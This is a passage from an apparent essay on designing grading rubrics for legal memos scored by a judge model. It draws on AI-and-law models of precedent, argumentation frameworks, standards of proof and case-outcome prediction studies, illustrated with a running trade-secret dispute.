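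In the second step, the opponent, Corbel, distinguishes the precedent by pointing to a difference that could justify another result. A difference helps Corbel only if a factor that favoured the winner in *K & G* is missing now, or a factor that favours Corbel now was absent then. Any other difference strengthens Harrow's case, so Corbel's lawyer will not mention it. Corbel has three usable distinctions: the product in *K & G* was unique, the defendant there knew that the information was confidential, and nobody there had shown the secret to an outsider. Corbel could also answer with a counterexample, a case that the defendant won and that is at least as similar to this one.

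In the third step, Harrow tries to downplay the distinctions, and the factor hierarchy shows which replies are plausible. Harrow's case lacks the factor "knew the information was confidential", but its signed promise can substitute because it supports a confidential relationship just as well. The missing uniqueness factor is harder to replace. If adhesives of this kind normally take years to develop, Harrow could argue that Corbel's four months show a competitive advantage, which also bears on value.

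When the opponent has an extra factor, the other side needs something that cancels it. If the customer had signed a promise, that restriction would have cancelled the disclosure, but it had not, so Corbel can emphasise this distinction. Harrow can still point to its employees' promises, which also concern secrecy, but those promises did nothing to stop the customer from talking.

The hierarchy matters because a reply can have the right form and still make no sense. Bench-Capon examines a program that explained decisions with formal definitions of substitution and cancellation but did not use issues. In one example, the defendant pointed out that the product was open to reverse engineering, and one of the replies the program allowed was that the defendant had bribed an employee. Bribery may show that someone took a secret improperly, but it has no bearing on how easily others could have worked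 the secret out. This reply would satisfy a rubric item worded "responds to the opposing side's distinction" but not one worded "answers the distinction with a fact that bears on the same issue". The second item should apply only where the precedent has a distinction worth answering.

### What an absent factor means

In CATO, disclosure to outsiders favours the defendant, but the absence of disclosure does not favour the plaintiff, because a plaintiff is expected to protect its secret anyway. CATO's designers looked for decisions in which judges had treated the absence of disclosures as a strength of the plaintiff's case, and found none.

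Security measures were the one HYPO dimension that could favour either side. Judges had explicitly said that a complete lack of measures helped the defendant, so CATO had one factor for security measures and another for having none. In many cases neither factor applies, because the plaintiff took some measures but not enough to count in its favour. Treating the two factors as opposites would wrongly assign one of them to each of these cases.

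Bench-Capon and Atkinson list three reasons why the factor for disclosure to outsiders might be absent: the plaintiff made no disclosures, made too few to matter, or disclosed the secret in a public forum, for which CATO has a separate and stronger factor. A single "not disclosed" value would therefore group plaintiffs who kept the secret with those who made it public.

The effect of leaving a point unraised also varies by subject. The program in *ANGELIC Secrets* (Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon) fills gaps in a case with default values. These follow the practice in the decided cases and favour the plaintiff on every dimension except dubious methods, where the plaintiff has to bring evidence. The defaults describe what courts tend to assume, which is different from the formal burden of proof on a jury's question.

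Criteria that penalise omissions need the same care. Suppose a rubric gives w points for discussing the customer meeting and takes away v points for failing to discuss it. If p is the judge model's score for the discussion, the two items together contribute

w p − v (1 − p) = (w + v) p − v.

The last term is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it has no effect on training. With w = 3 and v = 2, the pair acts like a single criterion with a weight of 5. The penalty only increases the topic's weight, perhaps by more than the rubric's author intended, and doesn't train the policy to treat silence as a separate kind of fault.

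An omission should have its own criterion only where experts treat it as worse than neutral, as judges did with a complete lack of security. Even then, the criterion should apply only where there was something to discuss. A memo should not lose points for leaving out disclosure if there was none, if it was trivial, or if the memo dealt with it under a heavier heading such as publication. It would be fair, however, to penalise a memo that counts the absence of bribery as a strength of Corbel's case, because it has misstated what the absence means.

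### Precedents as sets

HYPO and CATO show how to argue from a precedent, but not when a precedent forces a court's decision. Formal work on that question starts from a 1998 paper by Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor, who expressed each precedent as three rules. The first treats the plaintiff's factors together as a reason to find for the plaintiff, and the second does the same for the defendant. The third gives the winning side's reason priority over the other.

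From 2011, John Horty developed this into a theory of precedential constraint, an account of when past decisions force a new one. Let W be the set of factors that favoured the winner of a precedent and L the set that favoured the loser. In the new case, let W′ be the factors for the side that won before and L′ the factors against it. In the simplest version, which Horty calls the result model, the precedent binds if

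W ⊆ W′ and L′ ⊆ L.

The new case must have all the factors that favoured the precedent's winner and no additional factors for the loser. The winner's side then has a case at least as strong as one it has already won. Prakken gives a small example in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint*.

| Case | Plaintiff's factors | Defendant's factors | Winner |
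|---|---|---|---|
| Deception precedent | Deception, security measures | Obtainable elsewhere, disclosed to outsiders | Plaintiff |
| Bribery precedent | Bribery | Obtainable elsewhere, disclosed to outsiders | Defendant |
| New case | Bribery, security measures | Open to reverse engineering, disclosed to outsiders | Undecided |

The plaintiff cites the deception precedent, but it does not bind the court, because the new case involves no deception and the possibility of reverse engineering is a new point for the defendant. The defendant cites the bribery precedent, which does not bind the court either, because in the new case the information is not obtainable elsewhere and the plaintiff has security measures. The court may therefore decide either way without contradicting the earlier decisions.

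Prakken collects such differences in one set, (W \ W′) ∪ (L′ \ L), where the backslash means "without". Its two parts are the two kinds of distinction a lawyer can draw in CATO. In the result model, a precedent binds exactly when the set is empty. Prakken also proves that when two precedents with opposite outcomes both fail to bind, neither one's set of differences contains the other's. The court therefore can't choose between them on the ground that one has only some of the other's differences.

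The result model is narrow because it treats every factor on the winning side as necessary. In Horty's reason model, a court can rely on a smaller set R, drawn from W, that it considers sufficient to defeat everything on the other side. The precedent then binds if R ⊆ W′ and L′ ⊆ L. Suppose the court in the deception precedent said that deception alone was enough. A later plaintiff who was deceived but took no security measures, and whose information was obtainable elsewhere, must win. A decision against the plaintiff would rank availability above deception, but the earlier court ranked deception above availability and disclosure combined. Under the result model, the later court could decide either way because the security measures are missing.

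However, Horty gives no method for identifying R. Bench-Capon and Atkinson note that this takes a close reading of the decision and that readers may disagree. Expert grades raise the same problem. If a grader passes a memo with six good features without giving a reason, we learn that the six together were enough, but not which of them mattered.

Prakken shows that counting a factor's absence as a point for the other side never changes what the result model requires but can change what the reason model requires. Suppose a precedent had two factors for the plaintiff and the court said that the first was sufficient. Under the reason model, the precedent then binds a new case with only that factor. But if the absence of the second factor counts for the defendant, the new case has an opposing factor that the precedent lacked, and the precedent no longer binds. Similarly, a rubric that penalises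 omissions can override an expert's judgement that one good argument was enough.

All of this assumes that adding a factor that favors a side never weakens that side's case. In *Factors, Issues and Values*, Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon repeat a counterexample in which Henry dislikes jogging in the heat or in the rain, but enjoys it when it is both hot and raining. Analysts have to choose factors that do not combine in this way. Flat sums have the same weakness, since a criterion with a positive weight raises the score whatever else is present.

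A flat sum that gives positive weights to one side's factors and negative weights to the other's agrees with the result model wherever that model binds, because the new case scores at least as high as the precedent. But it also ranks all the other cases, and that ranking depends only on the weights. In *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022) give their formal model a third output for cases where the precedents allow either decision. A flat sum produces a number even when the experts' past decisions don't support one.

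The result model could still be used to check a rubric. If experts passed one memo, a second memo on the same problem with all the same merits and no additional faults should pass too. If it doesn't, either the experts were inconsistent or the rubric is incomplete. Courts also contradict one another, and *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) develops a way to resolve such conflicts using the dates of the decisions and the rank of the courts.

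### Whole cases and separate issues

Bench-Capon and Atkinson object mainly that these models treat a case as one unsorted bundle of factors. In one precedent, the plaintiff's security measures outweighed the possibility of reverse engineering. In another, restrictions on outsiders outweighed the disclosures made to them. A new plaintiff with both strengths and both weaknesses should clearly win, but neither precedent binds, even under the reason model, because each involved only one of the two weaknesses.

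They then work through six real decisions, all won by the plaintiff, in an order chosen for illustration. The table shows whether the earlier cases in the sequence settle each new one under the reason model.

| Case | What the plaintiff won on | Settled when comparing whole cases? | Settled issue by issue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *National Instruments* | Confidential relationship: the defendant's knowledge of confidentiality outweighed disclosure in negotiations | First case | First case |
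| *Bryce* | The same point | Yes | Yes |
| *K & G* | Value: a unique product outweighed possible reverse engineering. Improper means: restricted materials outweighed actual reverse engineering | No | No |
| *Televation* | Value, as in *K & G*. Secrecy: restrictions on outsiders outweighed disclosure to them | No | On value only |
| *Mason* | Value, as in *K & G*. Confidential relationship, as in *National Instruments* | No | Yes |
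| *Boeing* | Secrecy, as in *Televation*. Confidential relationship, as in *National Instruments* | No | Yes |

*Mason* concerned the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade. When whole cases are compared, *K & G* does not settle *Mason*, because Mason had revealed the recipe in negotiations. *National Instruments* does not settle it either, because others could work the recipe out. But the negotiations don't affect the recipe's value, and the ease of copying has no bearing on whether the distillery knew the recipe was confidential. Once the factors are sorted by issue, each precedent settles a different part of the case.

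The court in *Mason* argued in much this way. It cited earlier cases for the single point that a secret can deserve protection even if competitors could easily duplicate it, without comparing the rest of their facts. The court seems to have relied on Mason's security measures and not on the uniqueness of the drink, but the allocation of factors puts security measures under secrecy, not value. Bench-Capon and Atkinson notice this and keep the allocation anyway, while Bench-Capon's other 2021 paper lists security measures under both issues. The choice affects Harrow, which has no unique product. If security measures can support value, Harrow can cite *Mason* on value, *K & G* on improper means and *Emery* on secrecy, although none of the three resembles its case as a whole. If they can't, Harrow has no answer yet on value.

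Sorting by issue also reduces the number of precedents needed. Thirteen factors for the plaintiff and thirteen for the defendant can combine in about 67 million ways, but CATO had 148 cases. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues calculate that dividing the factors between two issues cuts the total to 20,480, and that using five issues with three factors a side cuts it to 320. Programs that predict outcomes issue by issue therefore abstain far less often. Similarly, in expert grading, twelve yes-or-no criteria can combine in 4,096 ways, but three separate groups of four have only 16 combinations each, or 48 in all, which a few experts could work through.

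Bench-Capon and Atkinson distinguish three types of precedent, each with a counterpart in a rubric:

- A framework precedent sets out which issues to decide and how they combine. Their example is *Lemon v. Kurtzman*, in which the United States Supreme Court laid down a three-part test for state money paid to religious schools. In a rubric, this corresponds to the choice of criteria and the formula that joins them.
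- A preference precedent settles which factors prevail when factors within an issue conflict. The rubric's counterpart is guidance on how to weigh considerations within a criterion.
- An ascription precedent settles whether a factor is present at all. *National Instruments*, for example, explains at length why the court did not consider the information open to reverse engineering. Graded examples that show a judge model where a criterion begins to be met do the same job.

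Weights can express only some of the preferences and neither of the other two types. If a judge model keeps accepting trivial precautions as security measures, the criterion for security measures needs better examples, and changing its weight won't help.

*Hierarchical Precedential Constraint* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2023) takes structure further by letting precedents bind at every level of a factor hierarchy, through a series of intermediate concepts. Bench-Capon objected that different facts can establish the same intermediate concept with different strength. Suppose a precedent holds that security measures outweigh disclosure, in a case where the plaintiff had told two suppliers the secret. A model that records only "disclosure" might apply that precedent to a plaintiff who had presented the secret at a conference. *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential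 Constraint* (Prakken and van Woerkom, 2025) responds to these criticisms, and the dispute is unresolved. The same error can occur in a rubric whenever a judge model reduces a criterion to yes or no and a later criterion uses only that answer.

A flat sum also puts all the factors in one bundle, so an irrelevant strength can make up for a fatal weakness. This is the opposite of the error that arises when a court compares whole cases, where an irrelevant weakness can stop a good precedent from applying. Suppose Harrow had no security measures, but could prove that Corbel bribed the engineer, received Harrow's tools, used restricted materials and sold an identical product. With equal weights, Harrow leads by four factors to one. It still loses, because all four concern what Corbel did and none of them makes the formula a secret.

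Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues need few comparisons because the law does not let misappropriation make up for the lack of a secret. If courts did weigh one against the other, the two-issue version would need up to 16,384 further comparisons. A flat sum fixes the result of all those comparisons anyway, through weights that its author probably chose for other reasons.

A rubric can avoid the problem by weighing considerations within each issue and joining the issues with "and" or "or". How finely to divide the issues is a matter of judgement. Bench-Capon and Atkinson observe that finer issues let precedents settle more cases, and they call for experiments on the effect. But if the division went so far that locked doors, signed promises and visitor rules were separate issues joined by "and", the rubric would wrongly require Harrow to have all three.

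## Theory: argument structure and standards of proof

Joining issues with "and" and "or" does not capture how the parties answer each other's arguments. Corbel answers Harrow's claim with its laboratory story, and Harrow may have a reply. Whether the claim succeeds depends on the outcome of this exchange. AI researchers have developed several ways to compute that outcome from a record of who argued what against whom.

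### The last word

Dung (1995) presents the simplest method in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. It uses only a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which, regardless of what the arguments are about.

In Dung's example, two people whose countries are at war argue over who is blocking negotiations. The first blames the second's government for not recognising the first's. The second replies that the lack of recognition is mutual. These two arguments attack each other, and neither person has won yet. The first then says that the second's government is terrorist, which would justify withholding recognition. This argument attacks the second person's reply and is not attacked by any other.

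Dung's grounded extension is a set of accepted arguments, built in rounds. The first round accepts the arguments that nothing attacks. Each later round adds every argument that the set defends, until there is nothing to add. The set defends an argument if its members attack all of that argument's attackers. Here the first round yields the terrorism argument, and the second adds the opening accusation, because the terrorism argument attacks the accusation's only attacker.

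If the quarrel had stopped after two arguments, the grounded extension would be empty. Dung also defines a less cautious alternative, the preferred extension, as a largest possible set of arguments that do not attack one another and that together answer every attack on them. The two-argument quarrel has two preferred extensions, one for each speaker. Similarly, two memos on a hard legal question can reach opposite conclusions and both be defensible, while a cautious reader commits to neither.

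The same procedure applies to Harrow. Suppose three facts come to light in turn:

1. Corbel released an identical adhesive four months after hiring the engineer with the notebook.
2. Corbel's chemists bought a tin of Harrow's product and worked out its composition.
3. They did so only after Corbel's adhesive had gone on sale.

The first fact supports misappropriation, the second removes that support, and the third restores it, because an analysis done after the launch cannot explain the launch. Researchers call this last step reinstatement. The support changes even though all three facts are true, whereas in ordinary deduction a new premise never removes a conclusion.

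Because of reinstatement, a rubric can give a more thorough memo a lower score than a less thorough one. Suppose a rubric gives 1 point for each fact a memo discusses and 4 points for concluding that Corbel misappropriated the formula. A memo that discusses only the first fact reaches the right conclusion and earns 5 points. A memo that also discusses the laboratory work but not its date reaches the wrong conclusion and earns 2. A memo that discusses all three facts reaches the right conclusion and earns 7. A policy that has not yet learned to check the dates therefore scores higher by ignoring the defence. Awarding the 4 points only to memos that discuss the defence removes this incentive, because the three memos then earn 1, 2 and 7.

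### Three places to attack

Dung's graphs show that one argument attacks another, but not why. The *ASPIC+* framework shows why by building such graphs out of premises and rules. Modgil and Prakken (2013) introduce it in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* with an example. We believe that John was in Holland Park one morning, and the park is in London, so we conclude that he was in London. Jan then tells us that he met John in Amsterdam at about the same time.

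Jan's report first attacks a premise, our belief that John was in the park. We defend the belief by recalling that we saw him there while jogging. This makes the belief the conclusion of another argument, and Jan's report now attacks that conclusion. Then we learn that John is a suspect in a robbery in the park that morning and that Jan is his friend. This attacks the inference from "Jan said so" to "it is true", because witnesses with a reason to lie are not reliable, but it doesn't show that John was not in Amsterdam. Defeating Jan's report in this way reinstates our original belief.

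Modgil and Prakken distinguish strict rules from defeasible ones. A strict rule supports inferences such as "if John was in Holland Park and the park is in London, he was in London". The inference itself cannot be attacked, so anyone who disputes the conclusion has to attack a premise. A defeasible rule, such as "witnesses usually speak the truth", holds unless someone shows an exception or a stronger reason to the contrary. The framework can also use a ranking of arguments, so that a weak attack on a strong argument fails.

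Suppose Harrow argues that Corbel must have copied the formula because the two adhesives are identical. Corbel could attack the premise with tests showing that the products differ. It could attack the inference by showing that only one composition survives the heat, so any two working adhesives would match. Or it could attack the conclusion with dated records of its own research. Harrow needs a different answer to each attack: better tests, evidence of copying other than the match, or reasons to trust its evidence over the records. A criterion about Corbel's reply should therefore specify which attack the memo has to answer.

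Some researchers would turn every attack on an inference into an attack on a premise by stating the hidden assumption as an extra premise. Modgil and Prakken resist this, partly because critics have found that it can give counterintuitive results, and partly because people jump to defeasible conclusions. In a rubric, though, stating the assumption is useful because it gives a judge model a criterion it can check, such as "Explains why a match between the products points to copying".

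### Who must raise a point, and how well

An argument also depends on what the other side has disputed. In *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007) built this into a program called Carneades. It has three types of premise, which differ in who has to produce evidence.

| Type of premise | Before anyone questions it | After someone questions it | Example from Harrow's claim |
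|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary premise | Needs sufficient support | Needs sufficient support | Corbel used the formula |
| Assumption | Holds without support | Needs sufficient support | The engineer's signed promise is valid |
| Exception | Blocks the argument only if it has sufficient support | Blocks the argument only if it has sufficient support | Corbel got the formula by reverse engineering |

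Once someone with authority accepts or rejects a statement, that decision replaces the calculation.

These types make it easy for a rubric writer to decide when to penalize a memo for an omission. A memo should always support an ordinary premise. It may leave out an assumption unless the prompt gives reason to doubt it, for instance by mentioning that the engineer signed under threat of dismissal. It needs to discuss an exception only if the facts suggest one. The last two rules are activation conditions, and the rubric writer can determine in advance whether most of them are met by reading the prompt.

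Carneades assigns each statement its own proof standard, which determines what support is sufficient. Gordon and colleagues define three standards, all of which count only arguments whose premises all hold. The weakest, scintilla of evidence, requires at least one argument in favour. The best-argument standard requires an argument in favour that outranks every argument against. Dialectical validity requires at least one argument in favour and none against. Gordon and colleagues don't claim that any of these captures a real legal standard such as proof beyond reasonable doubt.

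The main example is a murder trial in California, where self-defence is an exception to the rule on murder. The defence concedes that the defendant killed the victim with malice aforethought, so at first the charge stands. A witness then testifies that the victim attacked the defendant with a knife. That is enough to raise self-defence, and the charge falls. A prosecution witness replies that the defendant had time to run away. There is now one argument for self-defence and one against, and nobody has ranked them.

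The result depends on who has the burden of persuasion, which is the burden that North Carolina's jury questions allocate. It differs from the burden of production, the duty to bring enough evidence to raise the question. In a criminal trial, the defendant has to raise self-defence, but the prosecution then has to persuade the jury that the defendant did not act in self-defence, so the charge fails if the two sides tie. In a civil suit over the same killing, the defendant has to persuade the jury, and a tie means the defence fails. Gordon and colleagues point to O. J. Simpson, who was found not guilty of murder but lost a civil case over the same killings.

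Rubrics can also set different standards of proof for different criteria. A 5-point penalty for an invented case might apply only if the judge model assigns a probability of at least 90 per cent that the case does not exist, while ordinary credit might require only 50 per cent. This takes one extra number per criterion. But all probabilities on the same side of a threshold have the same effect, so the policy gets no reward for an improvement that doesn't cross it.

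Carneades also gives no weight to an argument whose premise fails its standard of proof, which suits courts better than grading. Suppose the evidence is evenly balanced on whether Harrow's customer passed the formula on. Under the best-argument standard, the program does not accept that the customer did so, and the possibility does not count against secrecy at all. Some logicians object that such an argument is weakened but not defeated, and should keep some force as a "zombie". Gordon and colleagues answer that the party with the burden of proof on that point has lost the point.

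That answer has no counterpart when a judge model gives a probability of 0.5 that a memo meets a prerequisite, because the judge is unsure and nobody has failed to carry a burden. Hard gating gives a criterion no credit when the judge finds its prerequisite unmet, which discards the doubt. Soft discounting preserves the doubt by reducing the credit in proportion to it.

### A separate condition for every node

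Dung's graphs apply the same rule to every argument, accepting it unless an accepted argument attacks it. *Abstract Dialectical Frameworks* (Brewka and Woltran, 2010) instead treats each node as a statement with its own acceptance condition, which can be any function of the nodes that feed into it. In its version of the murder example, a person is innocent unless they are a murderer, a killer is a murderer unless they acted in self-defence, and self-defence requires a witness who is not known to be a liar. A killer with a credible witness is therefore innocent, but if the witness turns out to be a liar, self-defence is no longer accepted and the killer is a murderer.

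An acceptance condition might require all the supporting nodes and no attacking ones, more supporters than attackers, or a strongest supporter that outweighs the strongest attacker. It might also require the weights of the accepted nodes to add up to more than zero. A flat sum with a pass mark is therefore one kind of acceptance condition among many.

The other kinds matter because weighted sums cover few of the possible conditions. A weighted sum with a pass mark can reproduce 104 of the 256 possible conditions on three yes-or-no inputs, and 1,882 of the 65,536 on four. Many of the rest would never occur in law, but some do, including the Dutch rule on wrongful acts.

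Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues rebuilt CATO's factor hierarchy in this form, with a short list of tests for each of eighteen nodes. The first test that applies decides the node. For the plaintiff's efforts to maintain secrecy, the tests are roughly these:

1. Reject if the plaintiff took no security measures.
2. Reject if the plaintiff waived confidentiality.
3. Reject if the plaintiff disclosed the information in a public forum, unless it had protected the secret in its dealings with outsiders.
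4. Accept if the plaintiff took security measures.
5. Accept if the plaintiff protected the secret in its dealings with the defendant.
6. Otherwise reject.

Harrow passes at the fourth test. Its meeting with the customer makes no difference, because at this node disclosure to outsiders matters only for the exception in the third test. A lawyer may well disagree, since a court could treat the meeting as a sign of carelessness. But the lawyer can see which line to change, which would be much harder with a column of weights.

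### Questions that test an argument

Lawyers rely on many arguments that follow a standard pattern. Researchers call these patterns argumentation schemes, and each comes with critical questions that someone could use to challenge it. In the scheme for expert opinion, the premises are that a source is an expert in some field and asserts a statement within that field, and the conclusion is that the statement is plausibly true. Gordon and colleagues take its six critical questions from Walton's work:

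- How credible is the source as an expert?
- Is the source an expert in the right field?
- Does the testimony imply the statement?
- Is the source reliable?
- Do other experts agree?
- Does evidence support the statement?

On one view, asking such a question makes the argument fail until its proponent answers. On the other, the challenger must first bring some evidence. Gordon and colleagues use both, depending on the question. They treat the expert's credibility and evidence as assumptions, so merely asking about them puts the burden on the proponent. They treat the expert's unreliability and disagreement among experts as exceptions, which the challenger must support with evidence, because it is easier to show one instance of unreliable behaviour than to prove that there were none.

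Critical questions are a good source of criteria because they are specific and already written. Suppose Harrow has a chemist who says no laboratory could work out the formula in four months. A memo that relies on this opinion should establish that the chemist knows adhesives, and it should report the opinion accurately. If the prompt mentions that the chemist has lost a similar case after changing testimony, the memo should also address the chemist's reliability. But a rubric that rewarded answering all six questions every time would teach the policy to pad its memos with doubts nobody raised.

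Bench-Capon and Atkinson's legal argument schemes supply more relevant critical questions. One scheme covers knockout factors, which decide an issue regardless of any opposing factors. For example, if the plaintiff has waived confidentiality, there is no confidential relationship, even if the defendant had signed a confidentiality promise. The critical questions are whether the factor is really present and whether any precedent went the other way despite it. A criterion built on a knockout factor should include both checks, since wrongly finding the factor present would decide the issue.

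### Three elements at 0.6

So far each statement has been either accepted or not. Evidence usually leaves some doubt, and combining the doubts is harder than it looks. Schwartz and Sober (2017), in *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings*, discuss a negligence case with three elements: breach of duty, causation and damages. The plaintiff proves each to a probability of 0.6, which is above the civil threshold of 0.5. If the elements are independent, the probability that all three are true is

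0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216.

A plaintiff can prove every element of a claim even though the claim as a whole is probably false. The jury then finds for the plaintiff if it considers each element separately, but for the defendant if it considers the whole claim. Legal scholars call this the conjunction problem and have proposed several solutions.

Schwartz and Sober, developing a suggestion by Dale Nance, argue that the jury must find each element proved and must also find the whole claim more likely than not. They report that most American jury instructions are compatible with this view. In their *Appendix* (2017), they classify 47 sets of civil instructions and 45 sets of criminal ones, and find that 11 of the civil sets and 15 of the criminal sets create the problem. In the District of Columbia, jurors in a civil case must find for a plaintiff who proves each element. Vermont's instructions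 also mention each element, but then require jurors to decide whether the claim itself is more likely true than not.

Many verdict forms omit that second question. Daily Journal's *The special verdict paradox* explains that a jury with a special verdict form answers yes or no on each element, and the law treats liability as proven if every answer is yes. North Carolina's trade secret questions work in much the same way.

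This first answer suggests a rubric with a minimum score on each essential criterion and a separate judgement of the whole memo. Passing every minimum would not guarantee a high reward.

Schwartz and Sober also argue that 0.216 exaggerates the difficulty, because the elements of a claim are rarely independent. Evidence that a driver ran a red light bears on both breach and causation. The correct formula multiplies the probability of the first element by the probability of the second given the first, and so on. If breach has a probability of 0.6, causation 0.9 given breach, and damages 0.95 given both, the claim has a probability of 0.513 and the plaintiff wins. Three elements at 0.6 can have a joint probability anywhere from 0 to 0.6, depending on how they are related.

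Multiplying a judge model's separate scores ignores such links, as it did with the Dutch rule. To use the correct formula, the judge model would have to score how likely the damages calculation is to be right if the liability analysis is right, not how likely both are to be right.

The legal scholar Kevin Clermont, by contrast, defends judging each element separately. *Common Sense on Standards of Proof* observes that most law professors find this practice natural until someone shows them the paradox, and then condemn a plaintiff's win because the probabilities of the two elements multiply to only 0.42. *Conjunction of Evidence and Multivalent Logic* (2014) replaces classical logic and its probability theory with a logic in which statements can be partly true. In the usual version of such a logic, "A and B" is as true as the less true of the two, so three elements at 0.6 give 0.6. The matching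 rubric formula would take the lowest score among the essential criteria.

Other scholars propose that the jury compare the two sides' explanations of the evidence as wholes. Schwartz and Sober object that this may require a defendant to offer a story of innocence, which the law does not demand. In training, the equivalent is to have a judge model compare complete memos. Because nothing is multiplied, this avoids the problem, but it brings back the weakness of preference labels that rubrics were meant to fix.

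The choice can change which memo training reinforces. The table compares a memo that is mediocre on three essential criteria with one that is excellent on two and poor on the third.

| Formula | Scores of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | Scores of 1, 1, 0.3 | Which memo does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat sum, equal weights | 0.60 | 0.77 | Second |
| Product | 0.22 | 0.30 | Second |
| Lowest score | 0.60 | 0.30 | First |
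| Every score above 0.5 | Pass | Fail | First |

None of these is right for every rubric, partly because a score of 0.6 can mean two things. It may be the probability that a memo meets a yes-or-no criterion. The product of the scores then estimates the chance that the memo meets all the criteria, if the doubts about each are independent. Or it may be a mark for quality, in which case the product is not a probability and is too low for a memo that does three things fairly well.

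Products also shrink as the number of criteria grows. Ten criteria scored at 0.9 each give a product of 0.35, so splitting one criterion into several can lower a memo's reward even if the memo hasn't changed. Using the lowest score as the reward is less sensitive to splitting, but it gives the policy no reward for improving anything except the memo's weakest point.

### What a rubric can adopt cheaply

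Several of these devices need no new software beyond a slightly longer scoring formula. A rubric writer can label each criterion as an ordinary premise, an assumption or an exception, give it its own threshold, and use critical questions to word it. Acceptance conditions take little compute if the graph has no loops, because a program can start from the judge model's scores and work upwards, visiting each node once. Carneades forbids loops so that every statement gets a definite result.

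The main drawback is the expert time required. Santosh, Ashley and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* that the older systems, including those built with ANGELIC, a method based on abstract dialectical frameworks, modelled legal reasoning faithfully but needed expensive legal expertise. They expect language models to make it easier to model a legal field this way. An expert would still have to check the result, since a wrong exception near the bottom of a graph can change every statement that depends on it.

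A full argument evaluator is necessary when the graph has to come from the memo itself. The program would have to find the memo's arguments, decide which attack which and where, rank them, and then compute which survive. Brewka and Woltran show that this last step can be hard when graphs contain loops. For example, deciding whether a statement belongs to at least one preferred set is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large graph. But a dozen arguments form only 4,096 possible sets, and a computer could check them all. The difficulty is in reading the memo, where one missed attack can reverse the outcome.

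A fixed graph avoids that work only for arguments its author foresaw. Suppose a memo rejects Corbel's laboratory story because the tin its chemists bought was an older product with a different composition. If the graph contains only the reply about dates, the memo gets no credit for a good answer. The author can add a node worded "gives a sound reason, on these facts, to reject the laboratory story", which accepts either reply, but the judge model then has to decide what counts as a sound reason without help from the graph.

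## Tests of legal reasoning systems on decided cases

A model of legal argument can look convincing and still give wrong answers. Researchers have tested several of these models by having them predict the winners of real trade secret cases. The tests are relevant to rubrics because some of the methods the models were compared with were flat sums.

### Predicting a case issue by issue

Stefanie Brüninghaus and Kevin Ashley published Issue-Based Prediction, or IBP, in 2003. The program starts from a list of the CATO factors present in a new case and proceeds roughly as follows:

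1. It identifies the issues that the factors raise.
2. If all the factors on an issue favour one side, that side wins the issue.
3. If they conflict, the program looks for past cases with all the same factors on that issue. A side that won every one of those cases wins the issue.
4. If one side won only most of them, the program tries to explain away the exceptions. It discards an exception that contains a knockout factor unrelated to the issue, since that factor may have decided the case. If any exception remains, it abstains on the issue.
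5. If no past case matches, it drops a factor and searches again.
6. It combines the answers with "and" and "or", as the claim does: value and secrecy, plus either improper means or use in breach of confidence.

Most issues that no factor raises go to the plaintiff by default, according to *Issue-Based Prediction Basics*, a guide to an open-source version.

*Modeling Purposive Legal Argumentation and Case Outcome Prediction Using Argument Schemes* (Grabmair, 2016) reproduces the IBP program's analysis of *Dynamics*, a 1980 trade secret case. The plaintiff had a unique product, security measures and a non-disclosure agreement, but had disclosed its information in a public forum. IBP resolved the issue of confidential relationship for the plaintiff because the agreement was the only factor it counted on that issue. On secrecy, it found four cases with the same mix of factors, and the defendant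 had won all of them. On value, the only case it found that combined a unique product with public disclosure was *National Rejectors*, which the defendant had also won. Without value or secrecy there was no trade secret, so IBP correctly predicted a win for the defendant.

The step on value is weaker than it looks. The plaintiff in *National Rejectors* had taken no security measures, so it could have lost on secrecy however valuable its information was. IBP's data give only the overall winner of each case, so the program counted this loss as evidence about value. Knockout factors reduce such errors, but IBP uses them only to discard exceptions. Here the doubtful case was the only match, so there was no exception to discard. Experts' overall grades likewise don't show the reason for a failure.

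IBP would predict a win for Corbel on Harrow's facts. The only factor that bears on value is that the product is open to reverse engineering, so Corbel wins that issue and therefore the case, regardless of the precedents on the other issues. Counting one point per factor would instead put Harrow ahead four to three. If there were evidence of a competitive advantage, value would be contested and IBP would use precedents.

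### What the issues added

The first large test used 186 cases, 148 from CATO and 38 that researchers had analysed for IBP. IBP predicted the outcome of each case from all the others (leave-one-out testing). Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues reprint the results, including those for a version of HYPO that made predictions.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 170 | 15 | 1 | 91.4% |
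| Naive Bayes | 161 | 25 | 0 | 86.5% |
| HYPO | 127 | 9 | 50 | 68.3% |

A version of CATO, which compares precedents without IBP's logical model, scored 77.8 per cent. The logical model without precedents scored 72.6 per cent. The published counts for these two methods do not add up to 186, so their scores are only a rough guide. Brüninghaus and Ashley report that IBP's lead over its competitors was statistically significant and that both the model and the precedents contributed to its accuracy.

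HYPO scored low almost entirely because it abstained. When it answered, it was right in 127 of 136 cases, or 93 per cent, slightly better than IBP's 92 per cent. IBP's advantage was that it answered 49 more cases at almost the same accuracy. This fits the argument that precedents settle more when a court compares them issue by issue.

The comparison with naive Bayes matters more for rubrics. Naive Bayes is a simple statistical method that treats each factor as separate evidence. It learns from past cases how strongly each factor favors one side, then adds these weights in a flat sum to get the log odds of a win. It had no information about issues, elements or exceptions, yet it predicted only nine fewer cases correctly than IBP.

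### Contested cases

Grabmair later repeated the comparison without the cases whose factors all favored one side, since these are easy to predict. They made up about a third of the collection. Plaintiffs had won 74 of the remaining 121 cases.

The study's main purpose was to test VJAP, a new program that links each factor to the interests that trade secret law protects. The plaintiff has interests in property and confidentiality, and the public has interests in fair competition and in using public information. Bribing an employee, for example, interferes with fair competition. VJAP learns a weight for each factor's effect on an interest and builds arguments for and against the plaintiff on each issue. It then calculates confidence values for the arguments and passes them up a graph, predicting a win for the plaintiff if the final value exceeds 0.5.

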